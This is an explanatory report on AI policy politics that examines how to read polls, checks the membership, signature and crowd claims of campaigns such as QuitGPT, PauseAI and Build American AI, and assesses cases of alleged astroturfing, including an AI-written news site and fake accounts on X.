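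Defenders of briefed polls reply that considered preferences are worth measuring separately from first reactions, and that pollsters can show how far respondents moved by reporting opinions before and after the briefing. On testing decision-making AI, the short and briefed versions gave nearly the same result, so the objection matters little there. A briefed result is weaker as a forecast of a public fight over a bill, because real campaigns are rarely balanced and the side with more money may dominate.

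A more ambitious reply is to inform far more of the public. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* discusses "Deliberation Day", a proposal by Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin to have the whole country talk in small groups a few weeks before a national election. It also examines whether an AI moderator could make large-scale deliberation more practical. The Carnegie Endowment argues that AI summaries could let tens of thousands of people take part, still in small groups.

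Having AI agents deliberate on people's behalf would be cheaper still, but it loses some of the benefit. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between giving views to a single AI system and taking part directly. But people changed their own views less when agents spoke for them, and deliberative polls are mainly meant to produce considered opinions.

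Briefing respondents before asking their opinion is defensible if the sponsor reports the result as what people thought after a briefing, but not if the sponsor tells Congress that "79% of Americans support" a policy most of them have never considered.

### What pollsters have to disclose

AAPOR's members revised their disclosure rules in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires members to publish twelve kinds of information when they release results, which *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists separately. They include the sponsor and the original source of funding, the exact question wording and any earlier text likely to affect the answers, the population, the recruitment method, the dates, the number of interviews, the weighting and the checks for bad data. Members must also state the study's limitations and any use of AI.

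The funding rule is particularly relevant to AI politics. If a nonprofit commissions a poll with money from an AI company, the rule requires naming both. The Chamber of Commerce's poll on SB 1047 would fall short on the recruitment and weighting items.

Under the revised rules, pollsters who use opt-in panels may publish a measure of precision only if they define it, describe the model behind it and explain how they validated the model's assumptions. Otherwise they must say that they provide no such measure. The Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey, which predates the revision, gives a ±3-point interval and its formula but reports no check that the volunteers resemble other Americans.

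The code also says that terms such as "poll" and "survey" shouldn't describe data created by AI, and that anyone who mixes simulated and human respondents must say so clearly. These rules matter because governments have started to use simulated opinion, and eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* reports that no shared standard exists for when it is representative enough.

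AAPOR members must provide further details within 30 days of a request, such as how they manage a panel and how many people each subgroup result is based on. AAPOR also expects them to share anonymised data, though they may withhold it for up to a year. If a client misstates the results, the pollster must make a good-faith effort to correct the record. Under that rule, an AAPOR member who had run TechNet's poll would have had to ask for a correction when the press release dropped the word "national" from a question on security standards.

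The rules bind only AAPOR's members, and the association doesn't certify anyone's competence. They also require members to disclose the wording of any questionnaire "from which results are reported", which a sponsor might interpret as covering only the questions it chose to release. Readers can check for omitted questions by comparing the results with a published analysis plan.

### A checklist for reading someone else's poll

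A reader can go through these questions in a few minutes, given the topline and the methodology note.

1. Is the exact question available, with its answer options and the questions before it? Without them, the percentage isn't worth quoting.
2. Who paid for the poll, and where did that sponsor get the money?
3. Which AI systems and which rule did respondents read about? A result on deepfakes or hiring software isn't evidence about advanced AI.
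4. Would an opponent of the policy accept the description and the argument against it, and did the pollster mention a cost that supporters would mind paying?
5. Could people say they were unsure, and does the headline leave them out?
6. Did the pollster choose the respondents at random or recruit volunteers, and were all of them human?
7. Has the bill or the law changed since the interviews?
8. If the claim is about a subgroup, how many people were in it? If it is about a trend, did the pollster use the same wording and the same panel both times?
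9. Did anyone ask how much the issue matters to the people who supported the policy?
10. Does the headline use the same words as the question?

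## Can the membership, signature and crowd figures of AI campaigns be checked?

Campaigns on both sides of the AI debate also cite how many people have joined them, signed something or turned up. These totals can show how many people were willing to act for a cause, if the campaign explains what those people did and outsiders can check it. They can't replace a poll. Outsiders can check some of the figures closely and others only roughly, and they have to take a few on trust.

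### What counts as a member

A campaign's "members", "supporters" or "advocates" may be people who volunteer for it on weekends, or people who once entered an email address in a form. The table lists what a campaign can count, ordered from least to most commitment.

| Level | What the person did | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Ad viewer | Had an advert on their screen | Ranges in Google's and Meta's ad libraries |
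| Sign-up | Filled in a form | What the campaign spent on adverts, but not the list |
| Email sender | Sent a message, usually from a template | Legislators' own records |
| Donor | Gave money at least once | Election filings for larger gifts, tax filings for totals |
| Dues payer | Pays a set amount every year | Dues income divided by the dues rate |
| Attendee | Gave up a few hours | Photographs and reporters' counts |
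| Volunteer | Gives time regularly | Little beyond the organisers' word |

The order is approximate, since a $5 donation takes less effort than a careful letter. But far fewer people usually volunteer or march than sign up, so a campaign that publishes only its largest number doesn't show how many people do more than sign up. An old list that nobody prunes also includes people who have lost interest or changed their email address since signing up.

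### Build American AI's list

Build American AI, an industry-funded nonprofit that advertises for federal rather than state AI rules, has promoted a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* checked the claim against Google and Meta data. By the start of March 2026, the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on adverts asking for people's contact details. If the adverts produced the whole list, each name cost between $1.00 and $1.20.

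The adverts had 10 to 12 million views, which works out at one sign-up for every 20 to 24 views. That rate is very high, since social media adverts typically get clicks from only one or two viewers in a hundred, and not everyone who clicks fills in a form. Search adverts can do better, which may explain the rate, but many names may also have come from elsewhere, or the list may contain repeats. Transformer thought the adverts were the main source of names, and the group did not answer its questions. Leaders of Leading the Future, the super PAC behind Build American AI, later told the news outlet Punchbowl that the list had grown to nearly 1 million.

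The list is also weak evidence of what its members want. Some adverts asked people to help American AI "beat China". Others said that "Congress must act now" or asked people to back President Trump's call for a national standard, and someone who wanted strict federal safety rules could have responded to either of those messages. But Build American AI's template letter to legislators asks them to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Transformer judged that plenty of the people on the list were real but couldn't say how many, if any, were strongly committed to the group's aims.

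Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, called the list "vaporware", though he has an interest in dismissing it. His group also has a presentation problem, since it says it is fighting "Big Tech" but its only disclosed donor was Anthropic.

A list like this can be useful to its owner even if nobody on it does anything. The model seems to be Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created before the 2024 election. It graded candidates on crypto policy, set up local chapters and visited the Capitol at least four times. Few of its advocates became effective organisers, according to Transformer, but the industry could now talk about "the crypto voter" instead of the wishes of a few executives. Journalists who found little sign of such voters also had to mention Stand With Crypto's figures, which suggested otherwise.

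### QuitGPT's 2.5 million

The campaign with the largest number is QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT that began in January 2026, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC. In its early weeks, organisers counted more than 17,000 people who had said on the campaign's website that they had cancelled ChatGPT or pledged to do so. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, even this figure was hard to verify.

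By early March, after OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon, QuitGPT's figure was 2.5 million, about 147 times its earlier figure. Much of the increase came from a change in what the campaign counted. According to FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), the 2.5 million covered people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media. TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* quotes the campaign's banner, which described the number as an estimate from "website signatures, share counts on social media, and credible app usage data".

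That mixture makes it impossible to say how many people took part. Someone who signs the pledge, shares a post on two platforms and deletes the app could count four times. QuitGPT can't remove these repeats, because social media companies publish the number of shares but not who shared. People who have never used ChatGPT or who think the boycott is silly can also share a post. The definition also gets lost as others repeat the number. Alberto (2026) reported it as 2.5 million signatures in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*

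App data from outside the campaign does show a change. Alberto reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% after the Pentagon deal, while downloads fell by 13%. To convert the rise in uninstalls into a number of people, an analyst needs to know the normal level of uninstalls. If 20,000 Americans delete the app on an ordinary day, a 295% rise means 59,000 extra deletions a day, and if 100,000 do, it means 295,000. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and some people were leaving anyway. ChatGPT's share of the US market for such apps had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, before the campaign could have had much effect.

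The data therefore supports the claim that many people turned against ChatGPT that week, but not that 2.5 million did. Even 2.5 million would have been only about 0.3% of the app's 900 million weekly users. OpenAI could use its subscriber numbers from before and after to settle how many people cancelled, but only the customers who left know why. If QuitGPT counted only pledges from confirmed email addresses, for example, its figure would be smaller but much easier to defend.

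QuitGPT's supporters also had many different complaints, including the Brockman donations, OpenAI's work for federal agencies and military uses of AI. None of these amounts to wanting binding safety rules for advanced AI, so the campaign's total is very weak evidence of demand for AI safety regulation, however large it is.

### ControlAI and PauseAI

ControlAI's British subscribers have sent about one email through its tools for every five subscribers. lgonza (2026) and a co-author compared the campaign with others in the United Kingdom. In 2023 and 2024, Greenpeace's Project Climate Vote collected 223,737 pledges from voters and sent 10,315 emails to candidates, or about one email for every 22 pledges. ControlAI's rate is roughly four times as high.

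Some of that difference comes from how people got onto the two lists. Greenpeace volunteers knocked on doors and asked for a pledge, which many people will give to be polite, while ControlAI's subscribers had to fill in a form. The figures also aren't independent. Both writers acknowledge that they belong to a volunteer community that collaborates with ControlAI and that they took their data from ControlAI's impact report, website and staff.

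They also estimate that the emails alone persuaded only 5 to 10 of the 125 politicians who had signed ControlAI's statement on extinction risk by May 2026. Staff persuaded most of the others through more than 160 meetings with politicians. The figure of 125 is much easier to check than the 200,000 on the mailing list, because a reporter can phone each signatory. But it measures support among politicians, whom ControlAI could have persuaded even if the public had very little interest.

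PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, has given unusually candid figures for a campaigner. When a critic asked how many dedicated volunteers the group had, Miller (2026) replied in *One year of PauseAI UK* that about 20 people spend more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 turn up to events more or less reliably when asked. Miller would like 10,000 dedicated volunteers and gave the group about a 20% chance of reaching that number before AI transforms society, with its current funding and staff.

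*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days of the warnings about rogue AI agents in September 2026. The article doesn't give a source for the number or explain what signing up involved. A surge is plausible, since the group's name matches what many frightened people wanted, but signing up in the middle of alarming news is a small commitment. About 1,000 people joined the group's march in November. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most one in 20 new recruits marched, even if all the marchers were new recruits.

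### Petitions and open letters

Unlike an open letter, which relies on who signed it, a petition relies on how many people signed. In June 2025 a coalition of nonprofits petitioned the US Senate to drop the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) announced the total without explaining how the coalition had checked the signatures, or whether anyone had looked for duplicates or confirmed that the signers were Americans. The release names five of the groups as coordinators. If each of them emailed its own supporters, an activist on several lists could easily have signed more than once.

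The text people signed matters as much as the number of signatures. The coalition's examples of what the ban would block were mostly laws on sexual images made with AI, unsafe chatbot companions and children's data. Signing showed opposition to the ten-year ban, which people could oppose for any of those reasons without having a view on testing advanced models. According to the same release, Common Sense Media's ratings and research reach more than 150 million people worldwide. That figure describes an audience, though a careless reader could mistake it for a membership.

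An open letter is more vulnerable to a single false name. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Anyone could sign by filling in a form, and the early public list included people who had not signed, among them China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly denied signing. The institute stopped adding names to the public list until its checks caught up. Many of the famous signatures were genuine, including those of Elon Musk and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but the false ones gave critics a reason to doubt the whole list.

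A short list of prominent people is easy to check because a journalist can write to each of them. Sixty-three British politicians signed PauseAI UK's August 2025 open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, and Miller reports that several of the MPs among them later spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety. A speech in Parliament is better confirmation than an email because it puts the signatory's own words on the public record.

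### Checking a long list of signatures

Checking 200,000 names one by one is rarely practical, so an auditor checks a random sample. The campaign first has to define a valid signature, for example a real adult who lives in the country, signed once and confirmed it by email. The auditor then draws the sample, because a campaign that chose its own 1,000 names could choose only valid ones.

Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 names at random from a petition with 200,000 and finds that 780 are valid. The estimate for the whole petition is:

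$$200{,}000 \times 0.78 = 156{,}000$$

The 95% margin of error on the 78% is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{1000}} \approx 0.0257$$

The margin of error is about 5,100 of the 200,000 signatures claimed, so the petition probably has between 151,000 and 161,000 valid ones. A sample of one name in 200 is enough to show that roughly a fifth of the claimed signatures are invalid.

People who don't answer the auditor add more uncertainty than sampling does. If 780 of 1,000 sampled people confirm that they signed, 70 deny it and 150 never reply, the valid share could be from 78% to 93%. An honest report would give the whole range, not just the top figure that most campaigns would prefer to quote.

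Duplicates need different arithmetic, because an auditor who looks only at the sample will notice one only if both copies are in it. The sampling fraction is 1,000 out of 200,000, or one in 200. A single forged name has a 1 in 200 chance of being in the sample, so each forgery the auditor finds represents about 200 in the whole petition. For a person who signed twice, the chance that both copies are in the sample is about 1/200 × 1/200, so one such pair represents:

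$$\frac{1}{(1/200)^2} = 200^2 = 40{,}000 \text{ pairs}$$

Each duplicate pair contains one extra signature. If the auditor had counted both copies among the 780, a single pair would cut the estimate from 156,000 to 116,000.

An estimate that depends on one pair is very unreliable. If the list had only 10,000 pairs, the sample would contain at least one about 22% of the time, and the auditor would overestimate the problem fourfold. If it had 40,000 pairs, the sample would contain none about 37% of the time, and the auditor would see no problem. California's election officials apply a correction of this kind when they check ballot-initiative petitions by sampling, but their samples are usually at least 3% of the signatures, which lowers the multiplier to about 1,100.

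A much better method is to search the full list for each of the 1,000 sampled names. If 10,000 people signed twice, their 20,000 entries make up 10% of the petition, so about 100 of the sampled names will appear twice. The margin of error is about two percentage points. Software can also compare every entry with every other, without a sample, but it will miss a person who signed with two email addresses and two spellings of their name. Both methods require the full list, which only the campaign has.

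### Following the money

Outsiders who can't see a group's list of supporters can often see roughly what it spent to build the list. Google and Meta publish libraries of political adverts that give each advert's text, dates, and ranges for spending and views. Dividing the spending by the number of sign-ups gives a price per name, as with Build American AI. This price is a minimum, because the libraries leave out text messages, adverts on other platforms and any lists the group bought. A low price per name shows that people didn't find the campaign unprompted, but it isn't evidence that they are fake.

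Election filings can reveal a funder that a group doesn't have to name, because super PACs have to report where their money goes. Transformer used such filings to establish that Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025, about as much as the low estimate for the sign-up adverts. An investigator who finds nothing in a group's own filings should therefore check those of its possible funders.

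American nonprofits also file a public tax return, Form 990, which includes the group's total contributions, its income from membership dues and its own estimate of how many volunteers it has. But a group whose financial year ends in December can extend its filing deadline to the following November, so its return for 2026, the year of the midterm elections, may not appear until late 2027.

Dues give the best check on a membership claim, because few people pay every year for something they don't support. Suppose a group claims 100,000 members, charges $25 a year and reports $500,000 in dues:

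$$\frac{500{,}000}{25} = 20{,}000 \text{ members}$$

Even if every member paid the half-price student rate of $12.50, the money could support at most 40,000 members, less than half the claim. The method doesn't work for groups that let people join free, as most of the large AI lists do.

Paid-up members may also have joined for reasons unrelated to AI. The campaign group Irreplaceable organised a national walkout in October 2026 with 22 partner organisations, including the union National Nurses United. The union's members pay dues for it to negotiate their pay, and nobody polled them on a freeze on AI. An organiser could still add up every partner's members and claim to speak for all of them. Coalitions outside AI politics routinely do this. The British Together Alliance, for example, advertises that its members "represent over 7 million people".

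### Counting a crowd

The standard way to estimate the size of a crowd is to multiply the area it fills by its density. Herbert Jacobs, a journalism lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out the method in the 1960s by counting student protesters on a plaza below his office window. A loose crowd, where people stand about an arm's length apart, has roughly one person per square metre. A dense crowd has a little over two, and a packed one about four. An analyst marks the edges of the crowd on a map, divides it into sections and estimates the density of each from photographs.

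Estimates for a march in London on 28 February 2026 show how much figures can differ without a count like this. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300. Pull the Plug, which campaigns on the harms AI already causes and organised the march with PauseAI UK, estimated 500. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported the organisers' figure as "up to 500". Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), written by a volunteer, describes marching with "thousands of other people".

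A good photograph from above would probably have ruled out the highest figure. On a road 8 metres wide, at one person per square metre, 2,000 people form a column 250 metres long, while 300 people fill less than 40 metres. The photograph would not have settled the argument between the two organisers, because 500 people at that density fill about 63 metres, and so do 300 people walking further apart, at 0.6 per square metre.

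Both organisers' figures could also be right if they counted different things. Miller explains that PauseAI's figures tend to reflect the largest number of people present at any one time. The total who took part is higher because people join and leave during a march. Miller called the 300 highly uncertain, because nobody could see the whole crowd at once from where the organisers stood. The number relevant to AI safety regulation is lower still. Miller describes the two groups as equally represented, which implies about 150 people for PauseAI, though many marchers supported both groups.

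Crowd sizes also depend on how much work organisers put into turnout. PauseAI UK's protest in February 2025 was unusually small, which Miller attributes to being too busy to do the usual work. A difference in turnout between two marches by the same group may therefore reflect how much time the organisers had more than it reflects public opinion.

### Protests in autumn 2026

After the September warnings, activists in the United States and Britain held several protests. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) covered one at a technology conference. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) covered local parts of Irreplaceable's national walkout. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported on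 PauseAI UK's November march to Downing Street in London, and *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) described a march two weeks later by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug.

| Date | Protest | Scale claimed for it | Turnout in news reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | – | About two dozen (Torrez) |
| 20 October | National Walkout to Freeze AI | 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen outside OpenAI (KQED); dozens at SUNY Purchase, a college in New York State (News 12) |
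| 21 November | PauseAI UK, London | The group's largest rally to date | About 1,000 (CiudadCCS) |
| 5 December | March Against the Machines, London | – | Hundreds (Mills) |

The claims and reports about the walkout don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. KQED reported 50 locations, a figure that almost certainly came from the organisers, since a local broadcaster couldn't have visited them all. Even with that many locations, total turnout could have been small. If each drew two dozen people, as reporters saw in San Francisco, about 1,200 people protested nationwide, roughly as many as in London on one afternoon in November.

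The number of places is hard to confirm as well. Four days before the walkout, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed 22 locations, all marked "Details coming soon" and linked to the same sign-up page. That is far fewer than 50, but the list was incomplete, with no entry for San Francisco or SUNY Purchase, where people did walk out. To test the figure of 50, a researcher could look for a local news story or a dated photograph from each location.

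The London figure, by contrast, is clear, but neither article explains who counted the 1,000 people or how. If both outlets repeated one organiser's estimate, they count as only one source. If the figure is about right, turnout at PauseAI UK's marches more than tripled between February and November, and the rise is steeper if only half of the February marchers came for PauseAI. Miller had sketched a future in which protests double in size every seven months, while telling readers not to take the exact rate seriously. At that rate, about 720 people would have marched in November.

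In San Francisco, crowds shrank instead. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported hundreds of people marching past the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July, two months before the warnings. The protests in September and October each drew about two dozen. AI rose sharply on Navigator Research's list of priorities over roughly the same months, so a collapse in concern can't explain the smaller crowds. The July march was on a Saturday, while the later protests were on a Thursday morning and a Tuesday. Crowd size depends so much on the day and the organiser that a small crowd is about as poor a guide to public opinion as a large one.

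### When nobody outside can check

Outsiders can't check some figures, such as the size of a mailing list. A campaign can't publish the list, because the people on it didn't agree to that and privacy law may forbid it. Without the list, nobody else can look for duplicates, dead addresses or people who never signed up. The campaign could let an independent auditor check a sample in confidence and publish the method with the result. It could also publish how many people on the list opened an email, wrote to a legislator or gave money in the past year, which would be more informative than the total.

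Volunteer numbers are just as hard to verify, but exaggeration is easier to spot. If a group claims thousands of active volunteers but draws two dozen people to a rally in its home city, the claim is questionable. Crowd sizes can't be checked after the event unless someone took photographs that show the whole area. Outsiders can't check how many people are behind social media shares, because only platform employees could match the shares to individuals.

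An audit can't show what people thought they were agreeing to. Even if all of Build American AI's names belonged to real people who signed up once, the adverts would still have contained different requests, and a list with one line per person doesn't record which advert each of them saw. A campaign that wanted to provide more evidence could email its supporters a neutral question about the policy and publish the answers and the response rate.

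Legislators can check a campaign's claimed support in their districts more easily than journalists can, because constituents' letters and calls come to them. If a campaign claims a million supporters, an office can ask how many live in the district and compare that number with how many different constituents have written about AI in the past year. It would need to confirm that real people sent those messages, since a letter is as easy to forge as a signature.

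## Which AI policy campaigns have been accused of faking public support?

Both sides of the AI regulation debate accuse each other of manufacturing public support. The evidence ranges from briefing documents, computer code and election filings to little more than a suspicious resemblance. The table covers eight cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Case | Are the people real? | Do they hold the view? | Was the sponsor disclosed? | What the charge rests on |
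|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build American AI's influencers | Yes | Unknown; they got sample lines | Posts marked as adverts, no sponsor named | Documents and agency staff |
| The Wire by Acutus, a news site | No sign of human reporters | – | No owner named | Code for the AI writing, inference for the sponsor |
| Influencer posts on chips and "AI doomers" | Yes | Unknown; they probably earned money per click | Almost never | Tracking links for the payments, mostly inference for the clients |
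| Accounts defending Nvidia | Apparently not | No | No | Patterns across 400 accounts; client unknown |
| Humans First | Yes | Yes, at least on data centers | Not clearly at first | Records for the origins, inference for the motive |
| ControlAI's videos | Yes | One creator leans the other way | ControlAI says openly that it paid | Statements from both parties |
| Public First Action | Yes | – | Anthropic yes, most others no | Election filings |
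| September 2026 protests | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Appearances, and one advert offering pay |

Most of the accusers campaign on AI themselves, so their documents deserve more weight than their headlines.

### Build American AI's influencers

Build American AI, the industry nonprofit that apparently gathered most of its "grassroots" list through adverts, also paid social media creators to promote American AI. The campaign became public because its marketing agency, SM4, invited the journalist Taylor Lorenz to take part, and Lorenz wrote about it for WIRED. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, reprints much of the article in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026).

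Creators heard of deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. Build American AI supplied sample lines in the voice of a parent who had "just learned" that China might win the race and get the family's personal data. Uche Madson, who posts about motherhood to 412,000 Instagram followers, and Megan Linke, who posts about family life, both made videos about the importance of building AI in America. They marked the posts as adverts but didn't name the advertiser, so viewers couldn't tell that the sponsor was Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of a super PAC. Linke's video covered how AI keeps her organised, so her followers might well have assumed that the sponsor sold an app.

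The evidence for this case is strong. Lorenz received the offer directly, other creators confirmed getting similar ones, and a briefing document listed the groups the campaign wanted to add to the left-leaning women it had started with: left-leaning political commentators, business figures and male lifestyle influencers. A paid post that came with sample lines isn't evidence that its author holds the view, though nobody has shown that Madson or Linke disagreed with what they said, and many Americans do want their country to lead in AI.

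OpenAI replied that it had no corporate affiliation with Build American AI or Leading the Future and had "not provided funding or any other support to them", according to WIRED, as quoted by Obsolete. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of Leading the Future's main donors, but Transformer reports that he and his wife give in a "personal capacity". The press release's title therefore overstates the evidence by calling the network "OpenAI-funded", though Brockman's position makes it hard for an outsider to take the distinction very seriously.

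Undisclosed political posts are also easy to buy outside AI politics. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) found that 35% of the TikTok influencers in a sting before the midterms agreed to promote candidates without disclosing the payment.

### The news site with no reporters

The Wire by Acutus, launched in late December 2025, described its articles as independent reporting based on expert sources, but it named no editors and gave no bylines. In April 2026 a "Michael Chen" emailed Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode about an AI bill in Tennessee, offering only a written interview with loaded questions. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that investigates AI companies. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes a similar email from "Chen" in February, for an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

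Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, ran all 94 of the site's articles through an AI detector, which classed 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and only three articles as human. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's public code also suggests that AI helped produce the articles. It contained an editing form with a "Generate Story Draft" button and a box of suggested questions for an "AI interviewer". The operators published 42 of the articles even though the site's automated reviewer had marked them "needs_revision". At least one expert, a Harvard Business School professor, answered the site's questions believing that independent journalists ran it.

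So the AI writing is documented. The sponsor is a different matter, because Johnston's case depends on a chain of associations:

1. Only four posts on X had linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. The site also quoted Hynes and ran articles that suited Novus's clients.
2. Novus lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client.
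3. Zac Moffatt, who co-founded Targeted Victory, helps run Leading the Future.
4. The site's AI articles repeated Leading the Future's arguments.

The link to Novus is fairly convincing. The later links are weaker, since a consulting firm could hire Novus for many reasons. Only about 15% of the articles were about AI, and many of the others promoted drug makers, cryptocurrency or Republican Senate candidates, so the site looks like the work of a firm with several clients. As an illustration, if someone is 90% sure that Novus ran the site, 60% sure that, if so, it wrote the AI articles for Targeted Victory, and 70% sure that Targeted Victory would then have been acting for Leading the Future, the whole chain is about 38% likely.

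Consultants' past work makes the charge more plausible but does not prove it. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* cites a 2022 Washington Post report that Meta had hired Targeted Victory, allegedly to turn the public against TikTok. The article also found former Targeted Victory staff throughout Leading the Future and Build American AI.

Johnston wrote that the super PAC "appears to be" funding the site. The Tech Oversight Project dropped that qualification in its press release and presented Leading the Future's role as established. Landymore, in Futurism, called the links to OpenAI circumstantial. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that both Leading the Future and OpenAI distanced themselves from the site, which has published nothing new since the story broke.

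The site failed to fake public support because almost nobody read it. The greater risk was that others would repeat its articles, which the operators offered free to any publisher. They also made the site's text easy for AI systems to collect, so a chatbot could have presented its claims as ordinary news.

### Influencers on chip sales and "AI doomers"

In January 2026, a group of conservative influencers began attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a Republican bill to let Congress review exports of advanced AI chips. The posts began the day after President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, an article in the Midas Project's Model Republic, found that the influencers seemed to be using the same talking points. The bill's sponsor, Representative Brian Mast, accused them of taking money to copy Nvidia's talking points, down to the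 same spelling error. Daily Caller News Foundation noted that no direct evidence linked them to a paid campaign. A shared mistake shows a common source, but unpaid activists also copy talking points.

Ten months later the Midas Project had better evidence of payment, from more posts. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had promoted at least two dozen AI-related articles over more than a year. Their links passed through a tracking address that only Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company, seems to use. According to an archived copy of its terms, the company pays creators for tracked results such as clicks. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of these links also invited followers to sign up with Urban Legend as paid influencers. Even so, the article says only that the influencers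 were "likely" paid.

It is much harder to say who paid Urban Legend. One post was marked as an advert and named Build American AI, so the client for that campaign is known. The article connects others to Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that supports the Trump administration's approach to AI, partly because they promoted articles by its adviser Jordan Schachtel. Several campaigns also suited Nvidia. But anyone can pay to promote an article, and a company can benefit from a campaign without funding it. Some of the posts attacked OpenAI as "woke", which a group that depends on Brockman's money would be unlikely to fund, so there was probably more than one client. Three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI.

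Urban Legend declined to comment, and the three websites that the investigation suspected of publishing paid articles didn't respond. The influencers are real people, but Urban Legend runs campaigns for clients who sometimes contradict each other, so a legislator can learn almost nothing from these posts about what the influencers think, let alone what their followers think.

### The accounts that defended Nvidia

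A separate network doesn't seem to involve real people. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, also by Johnston, describes over 400 accounts that posed as day traders, a nurse's aide and other ordinary people. Since November 2025 they had posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit, mostly against limits on chip exports and sometimes against calls to slow the AI industry down. X listed about 80% of them as American but warned that nearly all of those locations might be wrong.

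Officials were among the main targets. Accounts replied "Peabrains" to the House committee on China and told one congressman they were starting to question his competence. A congressional aide reading the replies could have mistaken them for messages from angry voters.

Johnston traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. The same accounts have supported one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests they work for hire. Nvidia said it had recently become aware of the accounts and had tried and failed to find out who was behind them. Nobody has shown that the company paid for the posts or knew about them earlier, and a shareholder or a foreign government could also have had a motive.

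### Humans First

The AI industry's allies make a broader charge against advocates of AI safety rules. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, claimed that public distrust of AI was manufactured, according to Fortune (2025). He blamed billionaires in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. His evidence was research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced much of the funding of hundreds of groups to a small circle of donors. Her research helps identify who funds the groups, but it doesn't show that they changed public opinion.

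Humans First is the main example of an AI policy campaign accused of faking public support. Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, who worked for the Center for AI Safety, incorporated it in January 2026, and it launched in March as a nonpartisan movement of everyday people. In April it became a conservative group under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who helped organise the rally before the January 6 riot. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Schachtel called the campaign astroturf, arguing that effective altruists had created it to win conservative support for regulation and had left the founders off its website. Schachtel is on the other side of the policy debate, as an adviser to Innovation Council Action.

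The claims about Humans First's origins are largely accurate. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that the Center for AI Safety started the group with a loan. Kremer said the group hadn't yet repaid the loan but wouldn't disclose its size. By early 2024, the center had received over $10.5 million from the philanthropy now called Coefficient Giving, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's unflattering details about the loan more credible.

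Kremer denied that Humans First was a front. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said that it had taken no money from Moskovitz and that he hadn't given to the center for several years. Even if so, the group's start-up money came from an organisation that Moskovitz's philanthropy helped to build. Humans First didn't answer Transformer's question about whether it had other funders.

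The rest of Schachtel's argument is an inference about motives, and some of the history counts against it. Schachtel describes Joe Allen, a conservative writer and former *War Room* correspondent, as recruited for appearances, but Allen was already summing up his views as "Humans First" in May 2025, before talks with the center about founding the group began that summer. Allen doesn't share the center staff's fear that AI will lead to collective ruin, and he left when the group dropped its nonpartisan approach.

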